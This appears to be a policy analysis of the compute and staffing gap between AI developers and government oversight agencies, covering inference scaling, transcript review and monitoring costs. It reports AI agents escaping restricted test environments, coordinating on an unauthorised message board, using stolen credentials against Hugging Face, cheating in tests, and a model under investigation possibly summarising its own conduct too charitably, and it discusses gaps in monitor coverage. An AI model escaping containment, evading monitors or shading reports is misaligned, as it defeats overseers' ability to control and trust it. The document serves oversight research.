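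Restrictions on release lengthen a developer's lead over everyone outside the company. The American government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and its export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for a time. If employees kept using the models during those periods, their advantage grew. A government that holds back a model for safety reasons can therefore put its own oversight agency further behind, unless it arranges for the agency to have access in the meantime.

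The public version of a model may also be less useful than the internal one. Developers train public versions to refuse harmful requests and add filters to them, while their own researchers often use what Kwon and Casper call "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An agency's analyst agent could refuse to explain the malicious code in a cyberattack the agency is investigating. The European Commission's right to employee-level access solves this problem for the model under evaluation, but probably not for the models it uses as analysts.

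An agency can avoid these restrictions by running open-weight models. These trail the best closed models by about four months in general capability and six to seven months in cyber. With capability doubling every four months, the best closed models are twice as capable in general and about three times as capable in cyber work. The lags presumably start at the closed model's public release. If the developer's staff had the model five or six weeks earlier, the factors rise to about 2.5 and nearly four.

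In return, the agency pays only for chips, not the developer's profit margin. Based on Anthropic's figures, it could get up to 6.7 times as many tokens for its money if it ran a model of similar size as efficiently as Anthropic does. It may also pay less for its chips. Google is reportedly paying SpaceX about twice the spot price for a large block of chips, because a developer needs a big, secure and dependable supply. An agency that needs a few hundred chips could often use whatever is available at short notice, though transcripts containing a company's secrets would require more security than the cheapest providers offer.

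Whether 6.7 times as many tokens make up for a model half as capable depends on the task. Suppose the best closed model can complete tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and the best open-weight model can complete tasks that take four. Both models can summarise a transcript that a person could read in an hour, so the agency should use the open-weight model and read far more transcripts. Tracing a fault through a large body of code might take a person six hours, so the open-weight model will usually fail at it. For that task, the agency would do better to pay the developer's price for fewer attempts by the closed model.

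## What additional inference compute buys

A developer with 1,000 times an agency's inference compute may learn less than 1,000 times as much. Doubling the number of tokens usually lets agents read twice as many transcripts, but it rarely doubles their chance of solving a hard problem they have already spent hours on.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI work can use more compute. One is that the task is larger, since the tokens needed grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would take to do it. The other is that the AI uses more tokens on a task of the same size, where the returns can become very poor. An agency with extra tokens can similarly use them to give its agents more questions or to let them work longer on each one.

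### More tokens for the same task

Much of the public evidence on depth comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and mainly from cybersecurity, where a test can show automatically whether an agent has succeeded. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested how well seven models could attack two simulated networks, a corporate network where the full attack takes 32 steps and an industrial control system where it takes seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the person running the model. Performance rose roughly logarithmically, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount, with no observed plateau.

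Better models improved performance more than extra tokens did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. The average rose almost sixfold in eighteen months, while using ten times as many tokens improved performance by a factor of 1.6 at most. An agency choosing between a much newer model and ten times the tokens should probably take the newer model.

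No model finished either network in that study. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a few months later, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the corporate network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. Neither network had active defenders, so these results are weak evidence about attacks on well-defended organisations.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a joint study with Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Each organisation ran some of its private tests with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 agent steps (turns). Newer models gained more from the large budgets than older ones. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

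Success rates again rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the curve continued, a 50 percent success rate would take about 650 million tokens, 13 times the 50 million in the example.

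McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work beyond cybersecurity in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and added existing results from two cyber benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models. On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. It could submit many answers in one attempt, and when its working memory filled up, it replaced the older part with a summary.

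The table shows the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual budget. The last column puts the gains on a common scale, on the assumption that each curve is logarithmic.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Increase | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 | 11.7 |
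| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain is small only because its usual budget is already close to the larger one. On HealthBench, 625 times as many tokens added only a third of a point. SWE-Bench Pro scores barely rise at the largest budgets but do rise at smaller ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. Gains also differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

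McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps when a model can do something useful with it, such as searching further, revising its answer or checking its work. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, likewise expects the largest benefits in tasks whose solutions are easy to verify, and adds tasks that have many steps or take people a long time.

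These conditions fit some of an agency's work better than the rest. When the agency tests whether a model can break into a simulated network, it knows at once if the model has succeeded. An agent investigating an incident gets no such signal, and may produce twelve explanations without learning that the ninth was correct. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's answers was right. When they scored only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Their curves therefore probably overstate how much an investigation would gain from more tokens.

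Some curves do flatten. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published scores and found that performance reached a plateau for models from every period he looked at. He also found that models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, the models trained with about a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the larger ones reached with 111,000. (He calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold, but his token counts give 14-fold.)

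His results and AISI's are compatible, because many of his benchmarks consist of questions that a model answers by reasoning alone, while AISI's agents can act and see what happens. Even on AISI's corporate network, McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models reached a plateau, Sonnet 4.5 (the oldest) at a low level and Mythos Preview (the newest) at a high one. An agency using a weaker model than the developer's can make up some of the difference with extra tokens, but only until the weaker model reaches its plateau.

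### When the test budget is too small

AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its corporate network test (the original study estimated 14). No model that AISI tested finished it with less than 30 million tokens. An agency that limited its tests to 10 million tokens would have seen every model fail and wrongly reported that none of them could complete the attack. A small token budget can therefore make findings false as well as late, and the error nearly always understates what the model can do.

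An agent tested on a small compute budget fails the longest tasks first, even if it could complete them with more compute. AISI found that the compute an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, though with a lot of variation. A larger budget therefore lengthens a model's time horizon, meaning here the length of task, in human time, that it completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about two hours to 14.

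The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Among models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. A horizon that appeared to double every four months at the smaller budget would double every two and a half months at the larger one. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models do better at large budgets mainly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably, while the number of tokens they need per solution has improved less consistently. An agency that keeps the same budget from year to year may therefore underestimate the capabilities of each new generation by more than the last.

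A fixed budget is still useful for comparing models over time, so AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens in its long-running series. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI says that results under the limit understate what models can do, so a government would be wrong to treat them as a ceiling.

Larger tests are affordable, up to a point. In the study with Irregular, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. (The price per token was much lower than the $10 per million assumed earlier for the American centre, probably because agents reread the same text at every step and developers charge less for repeated text.) At $10 each, five attempts at each of the 71 cyber tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,600 per model. But on Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, where models rebuild existing programs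 from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens, which would cost $1,200 at $60 per 50 million tokens. If each of the 355 cyber attempts used that many, testing one version of one model would cost about $426,000, or 4 percent of the American centre's regular annual budget.

Evaluators can't easily tell when an inference budget is large enough. METR (2026) notes that they often report the score at which performance levels off, which is impossible if it never does. They can instead choose a score and report the budget needed to reach it, but that yields no figure for a model that can't reach it. AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of score against budget. An agency that runs out of money while the curve is still rising can report its last score as a minimum.

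The agency doesn't always need to match the developer's budget. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at small budgets indicate what everyone else could. If the agency is concerned about a criminal group with $10,000 to spend on an attack, it should test at $10,000, even if the developer could spend $10 million.

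### Four curves

The effect of a compute ratio depends on the shape of the curve. In the table, the agency starts with 1,000 units of compute and the developer with a million, so the ratio is 1,000. Both amounts then grow a hundredfold.

| Result grows with | Agency | Developer | Ratio | Agency after growth | Developer after growth | Ratio after growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000 |
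| Square root of compute | 32 | 1,000 | 32 | 316 | 10,000 | 32 |
| Compute to the power 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Logarithm of compute (base 10) | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |

The first three curves are power laws, where the result is proportional to C^α for compute C and some exponent α. If R is the compute ratio, then

ratio of results = R^α

which stays the same as long as both sides grow at the same rate. On the logarithmic curve it is the difference that stays the same:

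difference in results = log R

In the table, the difference between the two results is 3 both before and after the growth, while the ratio falls from 2 to 1.6. The ratio doesn't mean much on this curve because it depends on the unit of compute. With a unit one-tenth the size, the starting results would be 4 and 7, a ratio of 1.75, but the difference would still be 3.

At FrontierMath's gain of 11.7 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, a compute ratio of 1,000 would put the developer's success rate 35 points ahead of the agency's, and a ratio of 300, closer to the estimate for analytic work, would put it 29 points ahead. At HealthBench's rate, even a ratio of 1,000 would put it only a third of a point ahead. Because success rates cannot exceed 100 percent, the developer's would also stop rising before the agency's did.

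The shape of the curve can depend on how performance is measured. Success rates in AISI's cyber tests rise with the logarithm of compute, but time horizons rise much faster. Twenty times as many tokens made the horizon seven times as long, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.65, between the linear curve and the square root. If this trend held up to a compute ratio of 1,000, far beyond the range AISI tested, the developer's agents could complete tasks about 90 times as long as the agency's agents could.

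The trend probably wouldn't continue that far. A budget of 2.5 million tokens is too small for many long tasks, so part of the gain comes from giving each task the tokens it needs. Redwood Research expects poorer returns once tasks have enough tokens. In its example for easily checked work, eight times the compute doubles the time horizon. With that exponent of one-third, a developer with 1,000 times the overseer's compute would have a time horizon ten times as long.

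All these curves apply only if the agency has enough compute to begin. If it can use 10 million tokens on an attempt at AISI's corporate network and the developer can use 10 billion, the compute ratio is 1,000, but the developer may see the model finish while the agency never does. A logarithmic curve fitted to average success rates would not show this difference.

### Depth and breadth

An agency can often learn more by spreading its tokens over many questions. In AISI's example, 50 million tokens are enough for either one long attempt with a 30 percent chance of success or 25 attempts at different tasks, each with 2 million tokens and a 5 percent chance. The 25 short attempts would produce 1.25 successes on average, about four times as many as the long one. They are the better choice if the agency wants as many answers as possible, but the other 24 tasks don't help if it needs to know whether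 a model can carry out one particular attack.

Breadth is linear until the questions run out. With T tokens, k tokens per question and Q questions,

questions covered = min(T / k, Q)

On the earlier assumption about their length, reading all 1,300 or so Hugging Face transcripts once would take 6.5 billion tokens. An agency with 65 million could read 13 of them. A developer with 1,000 times as much could read all 1,300, so its lead in transcripts read would be a hundredfold. If the agency had 6.5 billion tokens, it could read everything too. The developer's compute ratio would still be 1,000, but it could use the extra tokens only to read the same transcripts more closely or more often. (People would still have to check the summaries on both sides.)

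Reading the same material again can turn up something new. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if at least one gave a good answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate was 42 percent for the long attempt and 61 percent for the ten shorter ones. On HealthBench, where longer attempts had added almost nothing, it was 50 percent for the long attempt and 78 percent for the shorter ones. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the shorter attempts gained less than 3 percentage points. An agency using this method would have to work out which of the ten answers to believe.

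Newer models generally gained less from starting over. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. But on open-ended tasks, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents making one long attempt improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually did worse than agents that used the same number of tokens on fresh attempts. Human contestants in past competitions, by contrast, improved at an increasing rate.

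### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures from his collection that were still open in August 2026 and that they considered especially interesting and difficult. They gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

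Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try again, often with more money and a different set-up. It eventually solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. The first two solutions cost about $10,000 each, including the failed attempts at other problems, and the next three cost about $67,000 each. These attempts don't give a clean curve of solutions against spending, because the set-ups varied and some of the money went on solving the same problems again.

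The extra money made a difference to only a few problems. Astra solved one in all six of its attempts, for between $47 and $271. It solved two others in only one of three attempts each, for $363 and $617. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none. Some of these failures may reflect the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

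An organisation with a thousandth of the $220,000 would have $220, which is not enough for one full $300 attempt. Unless it happened to choose one of the two or three easiest problems, it would solve none, while the organisation with 1,000 times the compute would solve five.

Astra disproved the first problem on Erdős's list partly because the testing software undercounted its spending. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged for its tokens at a cheaper model's price, which let Astra continue past the spending limit. The solution cost $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the official score, which it would have raised from 2 in 68 to 3 in 68.

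Those 1.5 points include the answer to a question that had been open for 95 years. Average success rates give every task the same weight, but discoveries in oversight can also differ widely in importance. If a developer with 1,000 times the compute finds one extra flaw, it would barely change a benchmark average, but it might be the flaw that lets the developer's model escape from a test environment.

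By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came at once, when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI said in September that AI companies disclosed little about how they obtained their mathematical results, including how much compute they used. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's lead on these problems came from using more compute and how much came from having a better model.

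## What automation adds to a small team's capacity

More tokens help an overseer only if its staff can turn them into findings they trust. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented test of this, because METR published a detailed account of its methods and mistakes. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises trying to work out what hundreds of agents had done and why.

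### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI first invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood for two days, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI raised their rate limit for each return visit and also gave them a much larger set of transcripts for the third visit.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Rate limit (tokens a minute) |
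|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | about 80, later 285 | 150,000, later 1.2 million | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

The entries came from a message board the agents had set up without permission. Most were fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

No small team could have read all the transcripts. If they averaged five million tokens each, together they contained nearly five billion words, since a token is about three-quarters of an English word. A person reading 250 words a minute would need around 325,000 hours, or more than 160 working years, to read them. At that speed, the three researchers working ten hours a day for six days could together have read 2.7 million words, less than one average transcript.

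The rate limit mattered because the team ran twelve searches across the whole set. On the same assumption, those searches used 78 billion tokens and would have taken more than 32 hours at the first limit and just over three at the last. On a two-day visit, the first limit would have left little time to read the results.

### Who did what

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was already public, did most of the analysis. The researchers kept the work that depended on judgement or talking to people. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, spoke to nine of its researchers, asked for missing data, instructed the agents, read selected passages and wrote the report.

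For each search, GPT-5.6 Sol first went through every transcript in pieces small enough to process at once. It listed the entries most relevant to a question, such as whether any agent had tried to warn a human, then explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, sometimes started sub-agents to read a whole transcript, and wrote up its conclusions with the best examples. The researchers read these write-ups and looked up some of the passages. The analysis agents often managed large trees of sub-agents, so a finding could be summarized several times before a person saw it.

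At first, OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse hindered the team's work. OpenAI then gave the team a version of the model without the filters. METR calls this access crucial to the work. An agency with only a normal customer's access could have got stuck.

The agents did well where the team could compare their results with known facts. For example, they wrote a program that estimates the missing times of actions from the occasional clock readings in the transcripts. The team tested it on about 139,000 readings by hiding each one and estimating it from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

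### Two verdicts

METR first concluded that the investigation would not have been feasible in the time available without AI. Ajeya Cotra likewise said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the team could not have understood the incident without GPT-5.6 Sol.

The second verdict was that the agents were often unreliable and showed poor judgement. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", slang for low-quality AI output. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacker's use of stolen credentials without making clear that it was malicious. When the team had another agent review that case, it suggested that the third agent might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker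 had approval from "the board", which Semafor pointed out was the message board where the attackers were plotting.

The agents also wrote more than the team could check. At 500 words a page, reading 1,000 of their pages would take a person 33 hours, almost a fifth of the time the three had on site. The analysis from three of the twelve searches went largely unread. Near the end, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted about 110,000 messages by purpose, and nobody had time to check how much of the surrounding context it had received. METR believes a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

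GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and METR attributes about 5 percent of the activity to it. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable. METR did not notice the model lying but isn't confident it would have caught a lie. Cotra said the team would have found it very hard to tell if the model had been holding back the most worrying material. An agency could reduce this risk by having another company's model reread a sample, though the two models might share some weaknesses.

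The team's biggest problem on the first two visits was missing data, which more compute would not have solved. On the second visit, the team picked 100 messages at random and had agents search the 285 transcripts to find who wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agents identified the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, and the agents used it to trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced each one.

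According to Greenblatt, the team learned much of the story only on the third visit, and some of it only on the last day. The rate limit had also more than doubled by then, so the two effects are hard to separate. But rereading the first 285 transcripts could not have revealed what was in the thousand or so that were missing.

Greenblatt expects this kind of work to get harder, because he thinks the difficulty of understanding incidents is growing faster than better models can offset it. This incident was easier to analyse because the agents reasoned in ordinary language.

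### The limit set by human checking

The part of a job that people must do themselves limits how much agents can speed up the whole. Suppose a job takes people ten days, including three days of work that only people can do, such as interviewing staff and checking the main claims. Even if agents finish the other seven days' work instantly, the job still takes three days, which is about 3.3 times as fast.

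More generally, let h be the share of the original working time that must stay human, and suppose agents do the rest s times as fast as people. Then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

which approaches 1 / h as s grows. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which originally described how much faster a computer program runs on extra processors.

| Share that stays human | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Agents 1,000 times as fast | Limit |
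|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Compute hardly matters in the top two rows once agents are 100 times as fast as people. In the bottom row, going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed still nearly doubles the speed of the whole job.

The speed-up in the Hugging Face investigation was far greater than 3.3-fold. Its three investigators would have needed about 16 years to do 30 percent of the reading themselves. They finished in six days on site because they accepted a great deal of analysis that nobody had checked. This comparison exaggerates what the agents saved them, since without AI they would have searched for keywords and read a small selection. A team can always raise its limit by accepting unchecked analysis, but some of its findings will then be wrong, and it won't know which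 ones.

Agents also can't shorten time spent waiting. The team reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and published four weeks later, on 26 August. It spent six of those days on site and the other 22 on drafting, several rounds of comments and redactions from OpenAI, and waiting for data. If the on-site work had taken no time, the report would have come out only 1.3 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation, which would also trace the behaviour to the model's training, to take weeks or months.

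A fixed share of 30 percent is too pessimistic for some jobs. If an agency only wants to know how often something happens, its staff can check a random sample, and the sample size they need barely depends on how many transcripts the agents have read. Checking 200 results gives about the same precision for a set of 10,000 as for a set of a million. But an agency that accuses a developer of hiding a particular incident has to check that incident.

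### Which side the limit favours

Developers have to check their agents' work too, which reduces the benefit of their extra compute. Suppose an agency's agents are 10 times as fast as people and a developer's are 1,000 times as fast. If people must do 30 percent of the job, the developer finishes only 1.2 times as fast as an equally large team at the agency, compared with ten times as fast if people must do 1 percent.

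Developers usually have more people as well, however. When both sides have plenty of compute, each side's capacity is roughly its number of staff N divided by the share h that they must do themselves, so

D / A = (N of the developer / N of the agency) × (h of the agency / h of the developer)

The formula no longer includes compute, so if the human share is the same on both sides, the ratio of their capacities equals the ratio of their staff. The European AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, and the low estimate of a developer's analytic compute assumed 200 employees, which gives the developer 5.6 times the agency's capacity. This gap is much smaller than the compute ratio of a few hundred, so on these figures the limit helps the agency.

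Automation helps less once the agency has to oversee several developers. If its 36 people are split among five developers, each developer gets about seven, and the ratio rises to 28. The developer can probably also have people do a smaller share of the work, because its staff know their own systems and can often test an unchecked idea by trying a fix, whereas an agency may have to defend its conclusions in public. If the developer's staff need to do only 10 percent of the work and the agency's 30 percent, the ratio becomes 83. A developer can also move engineers from other projects within days, while the AI Office has trouble hiring.

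Even where the limit narrows the gap, it caps what the agency can do. With 30 percent of the work staying human, 36 people can never do more than 120 people could without AI. If better tools cut that share to 10 percent, the same 36 people could do the work of up to 360. The developer would gain just as much, and if the share kept falling, its advantage in compute would start to matter again. An agency that mainly carries out reviews of a fixed size should still welcome the change, but one that spends its time in disputes with developers has more reason to worry.

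### Agencies' own tools

Public agencies have been building tools for this kind of reading. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, published in October 2025, presents a case study of 6,390 transcripts from the British institute's own tests, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages. The institute was looking for faults in the tests, such as broken tools, and for typical ways models failed.

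The institute then worked with the company Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, a free tool that can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains how to use it. An evaluator writes a scanner, which looks for one thing in each transcript, such as a refusal or a sign that the model detected it was being tested. People read some transcripts before they design the scanner, and later check a subset of its results against the right answers. AISI suggests that several people may need to judge subjective questions, such as whether an output was harmful.

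Most of this human work doesn't grow with the number of transcripts. If designing and validating a scanner takes 40 hours and a person would need an hour to read each transcript, the scanner would make the job 2.5 times as fast for 100 transcripts and 160 times as fast for 6,390, ignoring the time it takes to run. An agency that runs the same tests on every new model can therefore gain much more from automation than one investigating an unfamiliar incident, which may have to write a new scanner for each question.

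The American centre used AI reviewers to find out how often models cheated in its tests. It had too many models and benchmarks to read every transcript by hand, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three AI reviewers checked each transcript, using a list of known ways to cheat and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence that the model had cheated from 1 to 10 and pointed to the relevant messages. The centre reported cases with an average rating of at least 5.

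Using three reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each one independently missed 20 percent of the cheating, all three together would miss less than 1 percent of it, but with identical blind spots they would still miss 20 percent.

Agencies can also share the work of building tools. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the American centre contributed to a joint paper on transcript analysis with the British institute and suggested features for Inspect Scout. A smaller agency could use the tool without writing any of it, but a developer could do the same.

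Transect, a newer tool from AISI, helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. That could speed up the work that people still do. If that work took 30 percent of the original time and Transect halved it, the maximum overall speed-up would rise from 3.3 times to 6.7 times, an increase that extra compute alone could not achieve.

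### Comparing the two sides

These cases are good evidence that automation raises an overseer's absolute capacity, but much weaker evidence about its capacity relative to a developer's, because overseers and developers rarely do the same task and publish the resources they used.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is between two searches of old test records. After agents in one of its cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people, the British institute scanned around 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's search covered about 230 times as many. After discovering that a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet during cyber tests, it had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review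 found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

The figure of 230 is close to the earlier estimate of the compute ratio, but that may well be a coincidence. Each organisation searched its own records, so the numbers largely reflect how many tests it had run. The institute had far fewer transcripts to search, and it could have covered as large a share of them as Anthropic did of its own. The number of transcripts also doesn't measure how closely the models read each one.

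The two numbers also don't measure how many of the results people checked. If staff at the institute checked a random 100 of its 40,000 results and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 3 percent. That would still allow for mistakes in up to 1,200 transcripts.

In the Hugging Face case, the outsiders had ample compute. Their $400,000 of credits came to about $22,000 per person for each day on site, while the median OpenAI researcher was using just over $600 a day at the time. But OpenAI chose to supply that compute, so the figure doesn't show what METR could have afforded on its own, or how independent it could be of a company paying for its tokens.

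OpenAI's advantage was clearest when it repeated METR's check for missing data, sampling 2,000 messages to METR's 100. METR found authors for three of its 15 messages about the attack, which was compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI found authors for 25 percent of the roughly 300 such messages in its sample, which narrows the range to between 20 and 30 percent. The extra precision made little practical difference, because METR's smaller sample had already shown that most of the evidence was probably missing, and only OpenAI could supply it.

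## When the amount to be overseen grows with the developer's compute

A developer's compute also creates work for the agency that oversees the developer. Each agent the developer runs leaves a transcript that somebody may need to read, and each new version of a model may need new tests. If this work grows as fast as the developer's compute, an agency on a fixed budget can do a smaller share of it every year.

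### What grows, and how fast

The volume of transcripts probably grows fastest. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the single cybersecurity evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Each agent can also run for longer, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When OpenAI's staff tried out one such model, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught.

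Model versions are harder to count because developers can change internal models continuously. Kwon and Casper point out that under the EU's code of practice, the developer decides which changes are big enough to matter for its safety case. California's SB 53 doesn't define which changes require a new disclosure between the quarterly summaries. An agency with ten versions to review may therefore be told about only one of them.

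The number of required documents grows slowly, because SB 53 requires four summaries a year whether the developer runs a thousand agents or a million, but accidents create a lot of work at once. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That is 10 to almost 40 times what METR and Redwood used, though they didn't examine how OpenAI's security had failed, which OpenAI also had to work out.

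### The cost of checking everything

Suppose that reviewing a developer's agents takes a fraction m of the compute the agents themselves use. If the agents use inference worth I a year, at the prices the agency pays, then

monitoring bill = m × I

and if the agency spends B on this work, the share it can do is

coverage = B / (m × I)

The best public figure for m is the rough 20 percent mentioned earlier, from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In OpenAI's system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more compute and look at the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish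 within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

If a developer spends $40 billion a year on compute and half of that on inference, monitoring all of the inference would cost about $27 billion at customers' prices, as estimated earlier. An agency that spent $10 million could monitor 0.04 percent of it. If the developer's spending grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has, that share would fall to 0.01 percent after one year and 0.002 percent after two. To stay at 0.04 percent, the agency would need to spend $160 million after two years. A monitoring method that cost a tenth as much would raise the share to 0.4 percent, but the developer's growth would bring it back to 0.04 percent in 20 months.

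The $27 billion is too high if much of the inference, such as customers' conversations with a chatbot that has no tools, doesn't need monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI hasn't said what share of its total compute it monitors. But 20 percent may be too low for an agency, because the OpenAI detectors that use the least compute work on the model's internal activity. An agency without access to that activity would need agents to read the transcripts instead.

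Developers have not always reviewed everything. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on their reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and left some runs with tools unmonitored. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR's researchers estimated OpenAI's monitoring could reach only about 75 to 94 percent of what its internal agents did with GPT-5.5 or stronger models. Even at 94 percent, an accident could still happen in the unmonitored 6 percent. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the Hugging Face attack began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour.

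By late October OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI also replayed the July incident with the new monitors running. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI cautions that nobody has published an independent check of this result.

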